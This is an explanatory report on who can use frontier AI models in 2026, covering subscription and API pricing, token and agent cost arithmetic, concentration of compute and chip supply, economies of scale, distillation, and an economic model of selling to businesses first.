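# Who gets to use frontier AI: concentration of supply, commercial pricing and their effects

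## What access to frontier AI means and how it is sold

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. At the end of 2026, the group includes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. All three companies are American. People use these models to write software, analyze data, draft documents and work through research problems, sometimes for days at a stretch. Hardly any of these users or their employers have a copy of the model. The developers keep the models on computers they own or rent. They charge for use by the month or by the amount of text processed, and sometimes sell only to approved customers. Access to a frontier model means being able to use it in practice, which requires an affordable price, available capacity and permission.

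Access matters more if AI turns out to be what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses, that improves over time, and that prompts inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of how businesses buy language models, treats AI as another. If that is right, a firm or country without the strongest models misses both a convenient product and the inventions that would have come from using it.

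### Models, tokens and agents

To train a model, a developer runs a very large computation over text and other data to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Most of the cost of training arises once. Inference means running the finished model, and every request adds a cost for chip time and electricity. A developer that earns its money from inference also has to recover the cost of training from that revenue.

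Some developers have published model parameters, including Meta, with its Llama models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models, modify them or sell access to them. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, so customers can reach them only through the developer or a company that has an agreement with it.

Sellers measure use in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. OpenAI bills tokens in three categories: input (what the customer sends), output (what the model generates) and cached input (text the model has already processed and can reuse). Demirer and colleagues explain that output costs more than input because a model can process a prompt in a single pass but has to generate output one token at a time. Reusing cached text, called a cache read, skips most of the computation and is often the cheapest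 item on the bill. Customers also pay for the reasoning tokens that many models produce as intermediate working.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Agents use far more tokens than conversations do, mainly because the software sends the model the whole session so far at every step.

### From developer to user

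Several companies may stand between a model's developer and the person who uses it. Demirer and colleagues describe the business market as a vertical chain. Creators train the models, and inference providers run them on large computer clusters. The providers include the big cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) and specialists such as Together AI and Groq, which typically serve only open-weight models. Aggregators such as OpenRouter give customers one connection to hundreds of models; OpenRouter charges users a 5.5 percent fee when they buy credits. At the end of the chain, a software firm builds an application that uses a model and sells it to its own customers. The companies in the chain connect through an API, an interface through which the customer's software sends requests to a model and receives the responses. The customer is charged for every token.

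One company can hold several positions at once. Google trains models and also runs a cloud. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 directly to subscribers and developers, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as outlets. Having more outlets does not necessarily lower a closed model's price. On its page *GPT-6 Astra*, Amazon's cloud, AWS, offers an OpenAI model released in September 2026 at the same price OpenAI charges, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Customers who need the processing to stay in one region pay 10 percent more. Open-weight models differ because nobody controls who may host them. Demirer and colleagues found some of them on sale from more than 20 providers, which compete on price and speed.

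### Price, capacity and permission

Price excludes users who cannot afford a plan that includes the model. In July 2026, only subscribers to OpenAI's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans could use its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) explained that free users and those on the $8 Go plan got a mid-range model, and only in ChatGPT Work, which is meant for longer tasks, and Codex, which is meant for coding.

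Users who have already paid can still be denied access when computing capacity runs short. Running a model requires chips, and when demand exceeds the supply, sellers ration use with rate limits (a maximum number of requests per minute, for example), queues and usage caps. OpenAI removed a five-hour cap for Plus subscribers after the release of GPT-5.6, then restored it in late August; according to Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026), it did so to manage computing resources. Paying more can ease these limits. Anthropic promises priority at times of high traffic to subscribers who pay at least $100 a month, which implies that a $20 subscriber is more likely to wait.

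Some frontier models and capabilities also require the developer's approval. OpenAI's public API price list, *Flagship models*, includes a cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, at $20 and $100 per million input and output tokens, and a life-sciences model, GPT-6 Rosalind, at half those prices. OpenAI reserves both for customers in its Trusted Access programs. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is on general sale, but safeguards send many queries about cybersecurity or biology to a less capable model. Security teams and life scientists can apply for verification, which adjusts the safeguards or, for security work, gives access to advanced capabilities on a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also requires Fable customers, by default, to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which some organizations with confidential records may be unable to accept.

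A user who gets past one of these barriers still faces the others. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* warns customers considering buying credits: "Credits pay for usage; they do not add model access."

### Subscriptions and their caps

Most individuals use frontier models through a monthly plan. The table lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans in late 2026, based on OpenAI's usage guide and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*.

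| Monthly price | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Free: a small model for everyday chat | Free: limited use per five hours and per week |
| $8 | Go | no plan |
| $20 | Plus: an estimated 5–45 GPT-6 Astra messages per five hours in Work and Codex; a weekly cap may also apply | Pro: more use than Free; Fable only with extra paid credits |
| $100 | Pro 100: no five-hour cap in Work and Codex | Max: 5 times Pro's use; Fable for up to half the weekly limit |
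| $200 | Pro 200: more use than Pro 100 | Ultra: 10 times Pro's weekly use; no five-hour cap for verified accounts |
| $500 | Pro 500: the largest allowance, plus the fastest service | no plan |

Free plans allow generous use of weaker models. IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Plans 2026* (2025), a vendor's comparison updated in October 2026, describes ChatGPT Free as offering unlimited everyday text chat with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of its generation, and separate limits on most other features. Advertising is meant to pay for part of this. OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* that it would test advertisements in the Free and Go plans in the United States and keep the more expensive plans ad-free.

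Anthropic's Max plan costs five times as much as Pro and allows five times the use, while Ultra costs ten times as much for ten times the weekly use, so heavy users get no volume discount. At $100, Fable is included in the allowance instead of costing extra. OpenAI's Plus subscribers can use Astra from the start, but the five-hour allowance that covers 350 to 3,000 messages to GPT-6 Luna covers only 5 to 45 to Astra, a ratio of about 70. At launch, Astra's API price was 100 times Luna's. The cap therefore works more like a compute budget than a message count, and a subscriber who chooses the strongest model uses it up fastest.

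A subscriber who uses up their allowance can wait for it to reset or, on many accounts, buy credits. OpenAI also sells some customers an instant reset of both the five-hour and the weekly allowance.

The monthly fee is a poor guide to what use costs, because sellers can change the usage allowance without changing the fee. OpenAI did this at least twice in the autumn of 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that in September OpenAI halved the usage included in Pro 200 but kept the price at $200. Existing subscribers kept the old allowance for a month, and OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient models. In November the company corrected what it called a billing mistake in GPT-6.2, and Barlow (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* that paying users would now reach their limits up to 40 percent faster. If that means they use up their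 allowance at up to 1.4 times the previous rate, the same fee buys up to 29 percent less work.

TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that OpenAI also merged the allowances for ordinary chat and Codex into one, but OpenAI's usage guide still describes the chat limits for its top model as separate. The article's title comes from a Plus user's complaint about the five-hour quota. One complaint is weak evidence about typical use, but it illustrates how hard it is for subscribers to know in advance what a plan will cover.

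### Seats, contracts and metered use

Organizations can buy seats, which are centrally managed subscriptions for individual employees. A Standard seat on ChatGPT Business has the same estimated range of Astra messages as Plus. It also includes GPT-6 Pro, the version of Astra for ordinary chat, which is available only to Business, Enterprise and Pro customers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. Larger organizations negotiate Enterprise contracts, some of which use credits while others bill in dollars per token.

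Software developers, and firms that build AI into their own products, mostly use the API and pay for what they consume. This removes the monthly cap, though rate limits remain. It also lets them calculate the cost of a task by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by its rate and adding the results.

Take an illustrative agent task that reads 10 million cached tokens, takes in 0.3 million new input tokens and generates 0.1 million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026 at $10 per million tokens of input, $50 for output and $1 for cache reads, as Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, records. The bill is

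0.3 × $10 + 0.1 × $50 + 10 × $1 = $3 + $5 + $10 = $18.

The task involves only 0.4 million tokens of fresh text, but the model re-reads about 10 million because at each step it re-reads everything earlier in the session. Suppose the agent works in two sessions of 50 steps, and each step adds 4,000 tokens, 3,000 of them input and 1,000 output. The model re-reads 4,000 tokens at the second step, 8,000 at the third and 196,000 at the fiftieth. The total is 4.9 million per session, or 9.8 million for both. A session of *N* steps that each add *a* tokens requires *aN*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens of re-reading, so a session twice as long needs about four times as much. Without a cache, the full input price would apply to all 10 million re-read tokens, and the bill would be $108.

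Real bills vary around this figure. Woolf estimates that the text is already in the cache for around 90 to 100 percent of requests, depending on the provider. At 90 percent, 1 million of the 10 million tokens would be billed at the full input price, and the $18 task would cost $27. The estimate also leaves out the fee for initially storing text in the cache. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds a surcharge for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens, but the prompts in the two sessions above are shorter than that.

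The same quantities would cost the following at other prices. The bills for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna use their launch prices from September, and the rest use current prices.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cache read, per million | Bill for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $18.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.40 | $10.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $8.40 |
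| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $2.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.18 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same input and output prices, so the $2 difference between them comes entirely from cache reads. That difference grows as sessions get longer. The table assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its newer models get better results with fewer output tokens, and a weak model may need several attempts or fail outright.

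Customers also pay more for speed. A customer who can wait up to eight hours for GPT-6.2 Astra pays 40 percent less than the standard rate, or $6.24 for the task. Ultrafast, OpenAI's quickest service, costs three times the standard rate ($31.20 for the same task) until the end of February 2027 and six times ($62.40) from March. Even at the standard rate, two such tasks on Fable 5.2 cost $16.80, most of what an individual pays for a month of Claude Pro. A company that would otherwise pay an engineer for a day's work will hardly notice that sum, but it may decide whether a student or a small charity uses the model.

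People disagree about whether this is a good way to supply frontier AI. Some argue that training and running frontier models is so expensive, and favors large sellers so strongly, that the market has room for only a few suppliers. Others argue that selling to businesses first is efficient because it directs scarce capacity to the uses customers value most and raises money for cheaper models later. Critics expect the people, firms and countries that use the strongest models most to pull ahead of the rest, which would widen other inequalities. Still others think the strongest models are too dangerous for general sale and would limit them to approved users.

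## The case that scale leaves room for only a few suppliers

Economists expect few suppliers in an industry where setting up is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that frontier AI is such an industry. A developer pays once to train a model, then pays a much smaller sum to fine-tune it for a particular use. Neither cost depends on how many customers the developer has. Korinek and Vipra consider inference, which is running the model to answer requests, cheap by comparison. Because one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, a developer can also spread its training costs over many industries.

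### Why a small seller has higher costs

Let *F* be the cost of developing a model, *q* the number of tokens the developer sells before replacing it, and *c* the cost of generating one more token. Then

average cost per token = *F*/*q* + *c*.

Suppose development costs $5 billion and the developer sells 1,000 trillion tokens. Development then adds $5 to the cost of every million tokens. For a rival that spends the same and sells a tenth as much, it adds $50. If inference costs each of them $3 per million tokens, their average costs are $8 and $53.

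The leader can charge $10 per million tokens and make $2 billion over the life of the model. At that price the rival earns $7 per million tokens above the cost of inference, or $0.7 billion in total, and loses $4.3 billion. It cannot charge more, because its customers could buy an equally good model from the leader for $10. To break even at that price, it would have to sell about 714 trillion tokens. It could spend less on development, but it would probably end up with a weaker model, because researchers have found that a model's performance depends in a regular way on the amount of computation used to train it. These relationships are known as scaling laws.

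The same arithmetic limits the number of developers. If customers buy *Q* tokens in total at a price *p*, and the sellers split the market equally, at most *Q*(*p* − *c*)/*F* of them can cover their costs. With total sales of 2,000 trillion tokens at $10 per million, the limit is 2.8, so the market supports two developers. If development then becomes three times as expensive while sales only double, the limit falls to 1.9, and the market supports one. Korinek and Vipra describe this as a growing force toward natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. They add that better models enlarge the market, and that it is unclear whether required investment or expected profits will rise faster.

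The $5 billion figure is a reasonable order of magnitude, though it rests on extrapolation and not on any company's accounts. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computation for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another that spending of this kind had grown 3.09-fold a year. Three more years at that rate gives about $3.8 billion for a 2026 model. Such estimates usually leave out trial runs, which would raise the total.

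Selling more tokens lowers a developer's average cost per token, but by less once the developer is large. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) assumes that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and that inference takes two per parameter for each token sold. Training therefore costs 3*d*/*t* times as much as inference, where *d* is the number of training tokens and *t* the number sold. For a model trained on 50 trillion tokens, increasing sales from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens cuts the average cost by 54 percent. Another tenfold increase cuts it by only 12 percent. The formula leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs. If they were included, extra sales would keep lowering the average cost substantially at higher volumes. Still, the formula suggests why scale might shut out small sellers but leave room for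 several large ones.

### How the leaders' advantages reinforce one another

An entrant needs researchers and data as well as money. Korinek and Vipra argue that having more computing power helps a developer hire, because researchers want to work where they can train the most advanced models alongside others who do the same. An entrant therefore has to pay a premium to lure them away. Good researchers in turn find ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Established companies also have an advantage in data. High-quality public text is running short, and one survey that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79 percent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, but Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms.

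User feedback is a weaker advantage than it first appears. Developers can train models on conversations with users, so the developer with the most users should improve fastest. Korinek and Vipra accept this but say that user data is not the main source of better models. They cite work by Gans showing that learning from data can favor firms that are behind, if additional data loses its value quickly enough. ChatGPT users also gain little when other people join, unlike members of a social network. Habit probably protects the leaders more, since many users stay with the product they know.

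Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer uses its best internal models to write code and do research, and so finishes the next model sooner. Its lead then grows unless further progress becomes much harder. In 2024 they could point to Google's statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company's prospectus to mean that its strategy centers on using AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The prospectus is evidence of what Anthropic intends, not of whether the plan will work. If it does work, the barrier would be harder to overcome than a large *F*, because an entrant that raised enough money still could not buy a model that the leader keeps for itself.

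### What one developer spends

Some of the best public figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public. According to Reuters' figures from an earlier draft, relayed by Dina in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, well over half of its operating expenses, and took in nearly $4.6 billion in revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that these costs reached $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier.

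Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its spending on compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, its first in the six quarters that the filing covers. A falling average cost would produce this pattern, but so would higher prices or cheaper chips, because the ratio compares spending with revenue rather than tokens. The spending total also combines training with inference, so *F* cannot be calculated from it.

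The figures are some evidence of the offsetting force that Korinek and Vipra describe. Over those five quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew about 31-fold, while its compute spending grew about sixfold. But one successful company may not represent the whole market, and Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic has so far used less of its investors' money than the headline sums suggest. Parekh reports that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Many large companies could afford the difference of about $9 billion, but far fewer could match what Anthropic has committed to spend next. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts commitments of at least $542 billion. Parekh adds up the amounts by partner and gets about $800 billion.

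Many of these contracts are binding. In the draft that Reuters saw, the commitments came to $518 billion over a decade, and Anthropic could not cancel about 80 percent of that sum or had to pay it regardless of use. Compute for inference would normally count toward *c*, because a developer with fewer customers would rent less of it, but when the developer has to pay for it anyway, the expense belongs in *F*. Research & Development World similarly quotes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, describing both training and inference as a big upfront cost. A developer with such commitments needs enormous sales. It also has a reason to sell idle capacity at prices barely above the cost of electricity, and an entrant would have to compete with those prices.

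### Who owns the compute

A few companies own most of the computers that everyone else rents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from five manufacturers and misses some owners. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* ranks Google first, with around 25 percent of all compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it from chips Google designed itself. The gap between these companies and others is likely to widen. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' projected capital spending at $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

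The companies that own AI compute are not always the ones that use it. Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so an entrant could in principle rent some of the rest. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and the top developers may use a much larger share within a few years.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have relied almost entirely on the five large owners. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, opened an inquiry into the resulting partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. In 2025 it published a study that, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined how such partnerships affect access to inputs like computing power.

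In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital. The deal gives Anthropic money and compute before its customers have paid for either. Amazon gains a large customer and a stake in its success, and much of its investment may return as cloud revenue. A startup without such a partner has to find the money elsewhere.

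The partners also share the revenue when a cloud company resells a developer's model. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic records all of this revenue as its own, then pays the cloud company for the compute and gives it a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20 percent of this revenue and did not pay for the compute.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are therefore Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors at once. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that the three may put their own need for compute first, and that they may learn things about its business that help them compete with it. Korinek and Vipra had the same worry about Microsoft, which in 2024 was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing its own models. They thought Microsoft could use that position to strangle OpenAI.

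So far the evidence for deliberate exclusion is thin. By September 2026 OpenAI was selling a flagship model through Amazon's cloud, which suggests exclusivity was not permanent. A cloud company that held back its partner would also hurt its own investment. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* quotes Amazon attributing most of a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter to its Anthropic stock. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that close ties can benefit customers too, because a combined firm adds one markup instead of the two that separate firms would add.

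To depend less on any one supplier, Anthropic has built software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also begun leasing data centers under a plan called Anthropic Direct, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Both steps reduce any one supplier's leverage over Anthropic, but they also add to what a newcomer would have to spend to gain the same independence.

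### Concentration further up the supply chain

The companies that own the compute depend on even fewer suppliers. Akimitsu measures each stage with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

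| Stage | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three: 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm: about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC: 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML: 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor. Lithography machines print the circuits, and packaging joins the memory and the processor into a working chip. Google depends less on Nvidia because it designs its own chips, but it still needs high-bandwidth memory, lithography and packaging.

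Akimitsu argues that losing a monopolist's supply is a greater danger than paying it a higher price. A rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, is a negligible part of the cost of a chip. If its share were 0.1 percent and its price rose tenfold, the chip would cost only 0.9 percent more. Without gallium, however, nobody could make the chip at any price. China, which produces about 99 percent of the world's gallium, began requiring export licenses for it in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

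Akimitsu makes this argument for minerals, but it is less convincing for the stages in the table, because memory and packaging may account for much more of a chip's cost than minerals do. If memory were 20 percent of that cost, doubling its price would make the chip 20 percent more expensive. Developers could then face both a shortage of chips and higher prices.

These chokepoints do not by themselves reduce the number of AI developers. A chipmaker has good reason to want many customers competing for its products, and Korinek and Vipra list Nvidia as an investor in several AI companies, including OpenAI, Inflection and Mistral. By Akimitsu's measure, use of the models is less concentrated than any of the stages in the table. But in a shortage, developers with long-term contracts, or with an owner that makes its own chips, would probably get the available supply, and an entrant would have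 to wait.

### Competition, copying and new entrants

Korinek and Vipra stressed that the market in late 2024 looked nothing like a monopoly. Sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all others a year earlier. In blind comparisons, OpenAI's best model had only a 55 percent chance of beating Google's. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of inference. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price falls to marginal cost.

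Korinek and Vipra do not regard this as a refutation, because at a price of *c* no supplier recovers *F*. Online platforms also competed fiercely and lost heavily for years, until most of the firms gave up and the survivors could charge more. AI showed early signs of the same pattern. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra connect these deals to the rising cost of continuing to compete.

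A more serious objection is that last year's frontier model keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, because chips improve, methods spread, and a follower can skip the experiments that failed. The developer in the earlier example spent $5 billion on a model and sold 1,000 trillion tokens, so its development cost was $5 per million tokens. If a follower can match last year's version for $500 million, it reaches the same cost per token by selling only 100 trillion. A small firm can then compete on cost, although with an older model. That model may not be far behind, since Epoch AI put the lag behind closed frontier models at about four months in the first half of 2026. Those who expect few suppliers can reply that the next frontier model will still cost more to develop than the last. How far that protects the leaders depends on how much extra customers will pay to get a better model a few months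 sooner.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, could make copying even cheaper. At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price of $40 per million output tokens, 100 billion tokens of its answers would cost $4 million, less than a thousandth of $5 billion. A developer copying the model this way would still have to train its own model, and 100 billion tokens might not be enough, but it would avoid much of the work of discovering what good answers look like.

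The leader can respond by banning distillation in its terms of service, blocking suspicious accounts or selling its best model only to customers it has checked. A model also can't be distilled until it is available, so distillation helps followers more than companies trying to take the lead. It could even reduce the number of companies at the frontier, because fewer investors will fund an original model if copies appear so quickly that its developer has only a few months to earn back $5 billion. The likely result is that many companies sell slightly older models and very few sell the newest.

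New entrants have nevertheless reached the top. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked among the best three. Korinek and Vipra took this as proof that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough, which is a demanding condition. Forlini reports that Musk's SpaceX has since agreed to provide Anthropic, one of the leaders, with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. The deal may mean that Musk's companies have more computers than their own models can profitably use, or only that they were offered a good price.

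Chinese developers are the stronger counterexample. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which 79 came from Chinese developers and 68 from American organizations. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter. If scale alone decided who could compete, so many firms should not have been able to enter, especially firms that US export controls cut off from the best chips.

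Both figures overstate how close the entrants are to the leaders. A list of 164 models in one year must include many that were never among the strongest. OpenRouter is a single platform, and the usage figure counts cheap and expensive tokens equally. The entrants have shown that many firms can build good models and find users for them, but not that many can afford to build the best.

Entry by Chinese firms has also done little to spread frontier AI beyond two countries. When Akimitsu calculates the HHI by the developer's country instead of by firm, it rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only part of the year. A buyer in Brazil or Kenya can choose among many developers, but nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

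## The case that selling to businesses first is efficient

Developers of the strongest models must earn back the cost of developing them. One argument for selling to businesses first is that they gain the most from these models and will pay the most for them, and that their payments let developers offer everyone else a cheap or free version. The claim that businesses are the best first customers and the claim that everyone else benefits need separate evidence, because the first could be true without the second.

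### Why large organizations might come first

The analyst Ben Thompson argues for the first half in Stratechery's *Enterprise Philosophy and the First Wave of AI* (2024). He compares today's models to mainframe computers, which companies bought to do their bookkeeping long before most people used a computer. A tool that assists employees pays off only if they change how they work, and Thompson thinks most would rather not. A company that bought Microsoft's Copilot assistant for $30 per employee per month still had to get its staff to use it. An executive can avoid that problem by handing a whole job to software.

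Thompson also expected companies to pay more for replacing workers than for assisting them. A model that reasons for longer costs more and responds more slowly. If it only assists an employee, the expense and delay offset part of a modest productivity gain. If it does the employee's job, the company compares its price with a salary, and even the most expensive model looks cheap. Salesforce, for example, planned to charge $2 for each call its AI agents completed. Thompson therefore expected companies to adopt AI through long projects directed by senior management, and thought that widespread consumer use might not come until a generation had grown up with AI.

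He was right about revenue but wrong about use. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by August 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. The business revenue also came from a product that only partly fits his scheme. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, credits coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. These agents do carry out whole tasks, but highly paid engineers use them every day to get more done, so companies found the models worth buying without having to replace their staff.

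Businesses' gains from AI are harder to establish than their spending on it. Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. Its chief operating officer then said it was hard to connect that use to more useful features for customers. Willison interprets this as a normal complaint from a customer who dislikes the price but still pays it. He may be right, but the spending is evidence only of what Uber expected to gain.

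Willingness to pay also depends on having money. Economists call an outcome efficient when it maximizes total surplus, which is what buyers are willing to pay minus the cost of serving them. By that measure, a firm that would pay $200 to save an hour counts for ten times as much as a student who could pay only $20, even if the model would change the student's life more. Someone who rejects this measure can accept everything else in this section and still reject its conclusion.

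### Who paid in 2026

Consumers supplied about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses now supplied most of it, months earlier than the company had expected, according to a CNBC report relayed by 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that total revenue rose by nearly 50 percent that quarter. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports that business revenue doubled from the previous quarter. If businesses supplied at least half of the $10 billion, consumer revenue grew by no more than about 20 percent.

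Anthropic has depended on businesses for longer. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimates that businesses provide roughly 80 percent of its revenue. The company's own filing separates metered use from subscriptions, which Sacra reports made up 79 and 21 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Those figures don't show how much revenue came from businesses, since companies buy subscriptions for their employees and individuals can buy metered use.

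In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 each. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of its revenue, averaging $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers paid an average of about $230, slightly less than the price of a year of Claude Pro. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that only 950 customers had reached $100,000 a year earlier.

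Some of these large customers are intermediaries. Willison cites a report from August 2025 that two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue of about $4 billion at the time. Part of what looks like business revenue therefore comes indirectly from individual programmers who pay for those tools. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are also hard to compare because OpenAI still counts only its own portion of some sales through cloud companies (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). Most buyers on those clouds are probably businesses, so OpenAI's method makes its business share look smaller.

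These customers mostly pay for new models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). That supports the first half of the argument, but the second half depends on what a developer does for buyers who cannot pay as much.

### Two versions for two kinds of buyer

A developer would like to charge each buyer what the model is worth to them. Charging buyers different prices for reasons other than cost is called price discrimination. It is difficult because buyers have no reason to reveal how much they would pay. One solution is versioning, in which the developer sells versions of different quality and lets buyers choose among them.

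Suppose a developer's potential customers are one firm and nine individuals. The firm values the frontier version at 200 and a basic version at 60. Each individual values the frontier version at 30 and the basic version at 20. Serving a customer costs 5 with the frontier version and 2 with the basic one. The table compares three ways to sell.

| Offer | Who buys | Profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
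| Frontier at 200 | The firm | 195 | 195 |
| Frontier at 30 | Everyone | 250 | 420 |
| Frontier at 160, basic at 20 | The firm buys frontier, the individuals buy basic | 317 | 357 |

The menu in the last row earns the most. The developer cannot charge the firm 200 for the frontier version while basic is on sale at 20, because the firm would gain 60 − 20 = 40 by buying basic and nothing by buying frontier. The frontier price has to leave the firm a gain of at least 40, so it can't exceed 160. (At exactly 160 the firm is indifferent, and a price slightly lower would settle the matter.)

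Compared with a single price of 200, the menu brings in nine more customers. But it also keeps the frontier version from these nine individuals, who each value the upgrade from basic at 10 when it would cost the developer only 3. The lost net gain is 7 per individual, or 63 in total, which is why total surplus is 63 short of 420. The developer accepts this because if it sold the frontier version to individuals at 30, the firm could pay 30 too. The developer would then earn 63 more from the individuals but lose 130 from the firm.

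This result depends on how many individuals there are. With one or two, the developer earns most by selling only to the firm, at 200. With three to 18, it earns most by offering the menu. With 19 or more, it earns most by selling the frontier version to everyone at 30. A developer with a few very rich customers will therefore hold its best version back from consumers unless the consumer market is large enough.

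The best case for the menu depends on the cost of developing the model, which the table leaves out. If development cost 300, neither single price would cover it, so a developer limited to one price would not build the model. The menu would cover it and leave a profit of 17. If development cost 200, selling the frontier version to everyone at 30 would also cover it, and the menu would only add to the developer's profit.

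In all of these cases, individuals pay exactly what their version is worth to them, so all of the surplus goes to the developer and the firm. This is partly because all individuals in the example are identical. If some valued the basic version at 35 and others at 20, a price of 20 would leave the first group 15 better off. The firm does not subsidize individuals, since each pays 20 for a service that costs 2 to provide.

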